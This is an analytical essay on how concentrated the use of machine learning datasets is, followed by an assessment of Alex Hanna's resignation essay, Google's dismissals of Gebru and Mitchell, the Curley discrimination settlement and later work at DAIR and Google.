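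- Model work over data work. They treated a dataset mainly as a means to better algorithms, and wrote less about how they had made and would maintain it.

ImageNet fits all four, so it was typical in these respects. But a team may have paid its annotators well and left the figure out because the conference allowed only eight pages and no reviewer asked for it. The omission still matters because readers can't tell that team from one that paid badly. The sample covers only computer vision, and datasets of text or medical records may follow other conventions.

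### Counting who uses what

Koch and colleagues studied how datasets are used rather than how they are built, in a paper that won a best paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They downloaded the records of Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software linked papers to the datasets they used. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation, and kept the 133 largest groups. Their first analysis covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

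They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has n datasets and xᵢ is the number of times that researchers used dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where x̄ is the average number of uses. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. Suppose researchers used three datasets 8, 1 and 1 times. The differences over all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 28, and the denominator is 60. That gives 0.47, or 0.70 after the correction. Equal use would give 0, and using only one dataset would give 1.

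The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. The estimated rise between 2015 and 2020 was 0.113, after adjusting for the size and age of tasks. The coefficient rose more slowly in language research, by an amount that depended on the statistical model.

Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, these accounted for 57.8% of dataset use. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language research. Most tasks had more datasets made for them than taken from other tasks, but researchers used the purpose-made ones less. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on a dataset made for image generation.

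Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Denton, Hanna and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no dataset can measure ability in general, because every dataset is a finite collection that someone made in a particular setting. A high score on ImageNet is therefore evidence of how well a system handles ImageNet's categories and pictures, and the claim that it can "see" needs further support. This limit also makes the borrowing of datasets matter more.

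The origins of the data were even more concentrated. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses that the researchers could trace to an institution. Under a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for over half, with Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft at the top. This concentration might matter outside research. In face recognition, for example, four of the eight leading datasets got their funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four made up about a third of all use.

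Two of the eight, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, have since been withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M after a privacy dispute. Paullada and colleagues note that withdrawal may achieve little, since copies of one dataset withdrawn in June 2019 remained available and kept appearing in publications. They also note that researchers have used the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset thousands of times as a practice exercise, although the studies behind it did not significantly reduce diabetes in the community.

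Koch and colleagues drew cautious conclusions from this because they also saw benefits in shared benchmarks. On a second measure, Pielou evenness, where 1 means equal use, the median task scored 0.69, which they called "fairly high". This measure showed the same trend towards concentration, but the median would not by itself support the summary that "a few datasets dominate".

Papers With Code's coverage is also uneven. It included 38.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences in 2015 and 68.8% in 2020. The missing papers had few citations, so they are unlikely to have introduced popular datasets, but they may have used obscure ones.

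### After Papers With Code

Nobody can now extend the count from the same source, Papers With Code, which disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the site's benchmark tables and links between papers and datasets as not fully recoverable. The company Hugging Face said it would continue the project, but it accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its own platform. Koch and colleagues published their data and code, so others can still check the original figures.

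Later studies cover narrower fields and use different measures, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable. The pattern looks strongest for language models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) divided credit for each benchmark among the institutions behind it and found a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. The leading institution held about 31% of this credit, while the institution that made the most models accounted for only 17% of them, so benchmark creation was more concentrated than model creation. Koch and colleagues had found language research less prone to concentration on a few datasets, but they measured dataset use within tasks, so the two results are compatible.

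Research on satellite and other geographic data has nearly the opposite problem. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the coefficient across 1,046 evaluations was 0.51, stable since 2023. Most papers did not test their models on a shared set of benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Less concentration therefore has a drawback, because it is hard to tell which model is best when papers use different benchmarks.

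Researchers can also reuse datasets without concentrating on a few. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), on research that uses data from students, found that 116 of 172 datasets had appeared somewhere before. Winning a prize didn't guarantee wide use, as two prizewinning datasets appeared six times each and another only once.

Recent evidence that researchers keep using flawed benchmarks comes from graph machine learning, which works with networks such as web pages and the links between them. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that old datasets with known problems, including one called Cornell, were gaining popularity. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on Cornell, every more elaborate method scored below the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that does not use the links. Because a model can do this well without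 the links, Cornell is a poor test of methods for analysing networks.

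## Hanna's resignation essay as testimony, and what followed

In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*, Hanna and Baker (2022) described how Google treated researchers who wrote dataset papers, as the two left its Ethical AI team for DAIR, Gebru's new research institute. Hanna's essay, "On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint", is dated 2 February 2022, her last day at the company. Dylan Baker, a software engineer, left at the end of the month. Both wrote for readers who already knew what had happened to the team's leaders.

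### The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, three of their Google colleagues, the linguist Emily Bender and one of Bender's students wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, and contained no new experiments. One of its warnings, close to the team's research on datasets, was that developers were using collections of text too large for anyone to document, so nobody could say what prejudices they contained. An academic who saw the paper told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

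In November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager read her the objections from a document he was not allowed to give her. She offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. She also told an internal mailing list for women that writing more documents about diversity was pointless because nobody held leaders accountable. On 2 December Kacholia ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the message to the list.

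Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the email alongside the account Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, gave his staff. Dean wrote that reviewers needed two weeks, but the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation.

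Gebru says she never resigned. Both sides agree that she set conditions and offered to leave if Google refused them, so they mainly disagree about what to call the result. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* notes that under California law, an employer who immediately dismisses someone who has given notice has fired them. Gebru had only offered to agree on a date, but Google plainly chose the timing. Dean's complaint about missing citations is a weak reason for a retraction, since authors can add them. The conference later accepted the paper.

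Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes about alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February for "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents. According to Bloomberg, Google also said she had taken other employees' private data, while a source told Bloomberg that she was copying emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination. These accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence for a legitimate complaint.

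Hanna took part in these events, so her essay comes from a witness who had direct access to them and had already taken a side. She sent Google's leaders the team's letter of protest, which, according to Fortune (2020), said the researchers had lost trust in Kacholia. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a Black vice president, in charge of its responsible AI work. Hanna called this "a betrayal", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*, because the company had acted without the team's knowledge and had not met the team's demands.

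### What a complaint teaches

The essay gives only a short account of Hanna's own experiences. She writes that senior managers yelled at her and her colleagues when they pointed out that products were harming a marginalized group, and that Google quickly promoted people with little interest in preventing such harm. She names neither the products nor the managers. She explains that her training in sociology taught her to look for the institutional causes of personal troubles.

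She draws on the sociologists Melissa Wooten, Lucius Couloute and Victor Ray for her account of those causes. Ray argued in 2019 that organizations themselves distribute power and resources by race, contrary to the common view that they are neutral until prejudiced people join them. In his theory, they give some racial groups more control over their work, make the resulting inequality seem legitimate, treat whiteness as a qualification, and often apply formal rules differently depending on race. He holds that this can happen without any manager intending it. Hanna applies the theory to Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which she calls "white tech organizations" although their rules don't mention race. She also sees the pattern in hiring committees that resist candidates of colour and don't answer to lower-level managers.

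Hanna's method comes from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, who studies what people learn about an institution by complaining to it. Someone who files a complaint finds out who can delay it and which rules managers enforce. Hanna concludes that people who complain understand the racial character of an institution better than the bureaucrats who run it. She says rules that are strict for marginalized staff are loose for white men and for Asian men of higher class or caste.

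This is a good argument for listening to complainants, because an employee who never uses a procedure may not know that it fails. But complaints are weaker evidence of how often it fails, because people whose managers solved their problems quickly have little reason to write a resignation essay.

Hanna advises tech workers to keep complaining, listen to their colleagues' complaints, analyse their own employers and install Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She regards complaint as a way of organizing. People who learn they have had the same trouble may stop treating it as a private misfortune.

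Baker's letter is more about employment contracts. Baker came to Google in 2017 through a programme that gave a diverse group of graduates lower-paid, fixed-term engineering jobs. Managers praised diversity, but Baker saw little change in whom the company hired from year to year. Baker also writes that temporary and contract workers, over half the workforce, did not get the perks that made full-time staff feel valued. Hanna and Baker both have a low opinion of management, but the division between employees and contractors is not the same as a racial one, and Baker gives no figures on how far the two overlap.

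### Checking the essay's factual claims

As quantitative evidence, Hanna writes that the managers of Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru, who arrived in 2018. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she was the first and that two more followed. Her account agrees with Hanna's claim but is not fully independent of it, since the two worked together and Hanna may have learned it from Gebru. Google's published diversity figures can't confirm or refute the claim because they cover much larger groups than the research scientists in one division. If the claim is false, Google could easily disprove it by naming an earlier recruit.

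Hanna also recalls a senior executive saying, at a staff meeting about Google's annual workplace survey, that Google Research had too few Black women to estimate their dissatisfaction without risking their anonymity. Withholding results for very small groups is an ordinary privacy precaution, so the remark is evidence of low numbers rather than of an attempt to hide unhappiness. The only source is Hanna's memory of the meeting, but if it is accurate, the survey could not report the answers of the women about whom it might have been most informative.

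Her third claim concerns the review rule that Dean cited against Gebru. She writes that nearly half of papers got approval within a day of their deadline, a figure she took from a post by Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the company's 2018 protests. Vice summarizes the group's data as showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Vice adds that Gebru submitted her paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), the group also wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper beforehand.

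The employees who compiled these figures were defending Gebru, and Hanna says that management never answered them. But several researchers separately told Bloomberg that Google had not enforced the two-week rule evenly. Together, the figures and the researchers' accounts are fairly strong evidence that late papers were common and that lateness alone does not explain what happened to this paper.

It is not yet evidence that Google applied the rule by race, as Ray's theory would predict. Testing that would require a list of late papers with their authors' race and what managers did about each paper, and no such list is public. Even if Google provided one, it would include too few Black women for a confident comparison.

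### Other explanations for the dismissals

Commercial interest could explain much of the same evidence. Language models were becoming important to Google's search engine, and an employee familiar with paper reviews told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. After Gebru left, the researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology. This suggests that a paper's subject could cause trouble whoever wrote it. Race may still have influenced how managers treated Gebru once the dispute began.

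Some colleagues blamed Gebru's conduct. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people avoided certain technical subjects for fear of an argument about race or gender. Gebru replied that one such argument had been heated but productive. Dean had supporters too. He had helped Gebru win a promotion, approved extra posts for her team and, with his wife, given $4 million to Howard University, a historically Black institution. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska, who had known him for 30 years, called him "a good human being".

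Dean's good intentions would be a defense against an accusation of personal prejudice but not a structural one, because under Ray's theory, well-meaning managers can run an unequal organization. Readers are also most likely to misunderstand Hanna here, because in everyday speech "white supremacy" refers to the beliefs of avowed racists, whereas she uses it for arrangements that keep white people ahead whatever anyone believes. TheBlaze's *Ex-researchers at Google accuse the company of being 'racialized'*, an unsympathetic report by a conservative outlet, presented the phrase as an angry accusation.

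The essay doesn't say what evidence would count against its argument. If explicit discrimination and formally neutral rules both indicate a white organization, an outsider needs some other way to tell such an organization from one that has few Black employees for different reasons. A comparison of similarly qualified candidates would help, as would records of who received exceptions to rules, but the essay contains neither.

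Google publicly defended itself mostly by citing the scale of its work. In 2021 a spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and had produced over 200 publications in a year. He also called many of the accounts of misconduct in the research division inaccurate. Gadgets 360 reported that Dean apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit and that Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals. Dean did not withdraw his criticism of her paper. In a staff survey that Bloomberg saw, approval of his record on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%, which suggests that dissatisfaction extended beyond a team of about a dozen.

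### The Curley case and the end of diversity targets

Hanna's essay names April Curley as another Black woman who had spoken out about Google. Curley joined in 2014 to recruit from Black colleges and says the company dismissed her in 2020 for opposing discrimination. She sued in March 2022, accusing Google of placing Black employees in lower-level and lower-paid jobs and of rejecting Black candidates as not "Googly" enough.

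Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $50 million. Atlanta Black Star's *Google Reaches $50 Million Settlement in Class Action Discrimination Suit* (2025) gave a figure of about 4,000 eligible workers in California and New York, an average of $12,500 each before legal fees. A federal court gave final approval in May 2026, finding the terms fair, reasonable and adequate, according to Ben Crump Law's *Ben Crump Announces $50 Million Settlement with Google* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyer. Google also promised to analyse pay for unequal treatment, be more open about pay, and limit compulsory arbitration of employment disputes until at least August 2026. It admitted no liability, and Newsday reports that it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

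The case shows that complaints like Hanna's extended beyond one research team. It does not establish that the allegations were true, because the court assessed the settlement rather than trial evidence. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. The settlement does not verify her claims about research scientists or paper reviews either, because the suit was not about them.

Other legal disputes suggest a more complicated pattern than the essay describes. Fortune (2022) reported that Google had paid $2.5 million to settle a US Labor Department case over its treatment of female and Asian applicants, and that a California agency was reportedly investigating harassment of Black women at the company.

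After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set a goal of having 30% more leaders from underrepresented groups by 2025. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) cites Google's own figures, which show that Black people's share of leadership posts nearly doubled, from a very low 2.6% in 2020 to 5.1% in 2024. They made up 5.7% of all employees.

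In February 2025 Google's head of personnel told staff that the company would "no longer have aspirational goals" for hiring, as The Star's *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets* (2025) reported. Google said that, as a federal contractor, it was evaluating changes required by recent court decisions and presidential orders. The decision supports the view that its 2020 commitments depended heavily on outside pressure, but it came three years after Hanna left and can't explain why managers acted as they did in her time. By November 2025 Google had also stopped publishing figures on the diversity of its workforce, according to UnHerd (2025), so outsiders no longer have even those broad numbers to compare with accounts like hers.

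### Hanna's work at DAIR

Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, a year after Google dismissed her, so that researchers could be paid by someone other than technology companies and the military. Hanna is still Director of Research at DAIR and also lectures at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley.

Since 2024, a DAIR project called the Data Workers' Inquiry has published accounts by people who label data and moderate content, many of them in poorer countries, about their own workplaces. The ImageNet study lacked such accounts. The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project, with partners in Berlin. Its name comes from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, and Hanna's resignation essay had already compared complaint to a "workers' inquiry". The accounts can describe pay, pressure and unclear instructions that dataset papers omit. The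 participants are not a random sample, so their accounts can't show how common each problem is.

Hanna has also moved from criticizing datasets to criticizing the AI industry as a whole. She and Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", wrote *The AI Con* (2025), whose subtitle includes "How to Fight Big Tech's Hype" (Family Action Network, *Alex Hanna, Ph.D*). They argue that "artificial intelligence" is largely a marketing term, that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that companies use inflated promises to justify replacing workers with something worse.

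The book has aged badly as a guide to what these systems can do. Models now keep producing correct new proofs, which a program that could only imitate the look of a proof would not do. Defenders can reply that producing a correct proof is different from understanding it. That is a real philosophical question, but an employer deciding whether to use a model for programming doesn't need to settle it. The book's arguments about labour hold up better. A capable system can still depend on badly paid annotators, and a company can still use it to replace a good service with a poor one. Greater ability also gives employers more opportunity to replace people, so the concern about jobs no longer depends on the claim that the technology doesn't work.

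### Denton's work at Google

Denton's publications at Google Research continue several themes of the earlier papers. A 2026 framework for measuring the "cultural intelligence" of AI systems defines the concept before choosing ways to measure it, much as the 2019 paper recommended for race. A 2025 paper gives developers a classification of the harms that language models can cause transgender and nonbinary people, based on surveys and focus groups with members of that community. Another study examines the limitations sections of papers from two leading language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Like the study of computer vision datasets, it examines what researchers disclose about their own work, but it uses AI to help sort the text.

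Some of this work concerns corporate power directly. Denton and colleagues held design workshops with 18 people from nonprofits for a 2025 study of partnerships between technology companies and community groups, and they discuss the unequal power in such partnerships. Denton also published a long critique of computer vision in 2024, while employed at Google, with Gebru, whose dismissal had started the dispute. They criticize the field's reliance on narrow measures of fairness and the use of its systems for surveillance.

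That is good evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that the company would stop such research altogether. It is weaker evidence about research on Google's most valuable products. In December 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed that Google had begun asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", including the categorization of race and gender. A list of publications includes only the projects that got through such reviews, not those that managers stopped or researchers decided not to attempt.

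In spring 2020, while Gebru was still at Google, she wanted to use data released by Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, to test whether skin tone affected how well Waymo's technology detected pedestrians. The project stalled during months of legal discussion. Waymo told Bloomberg in 2021 that the study had gone ahead, but that it would review the results before deciding whether the researchers could publish them.
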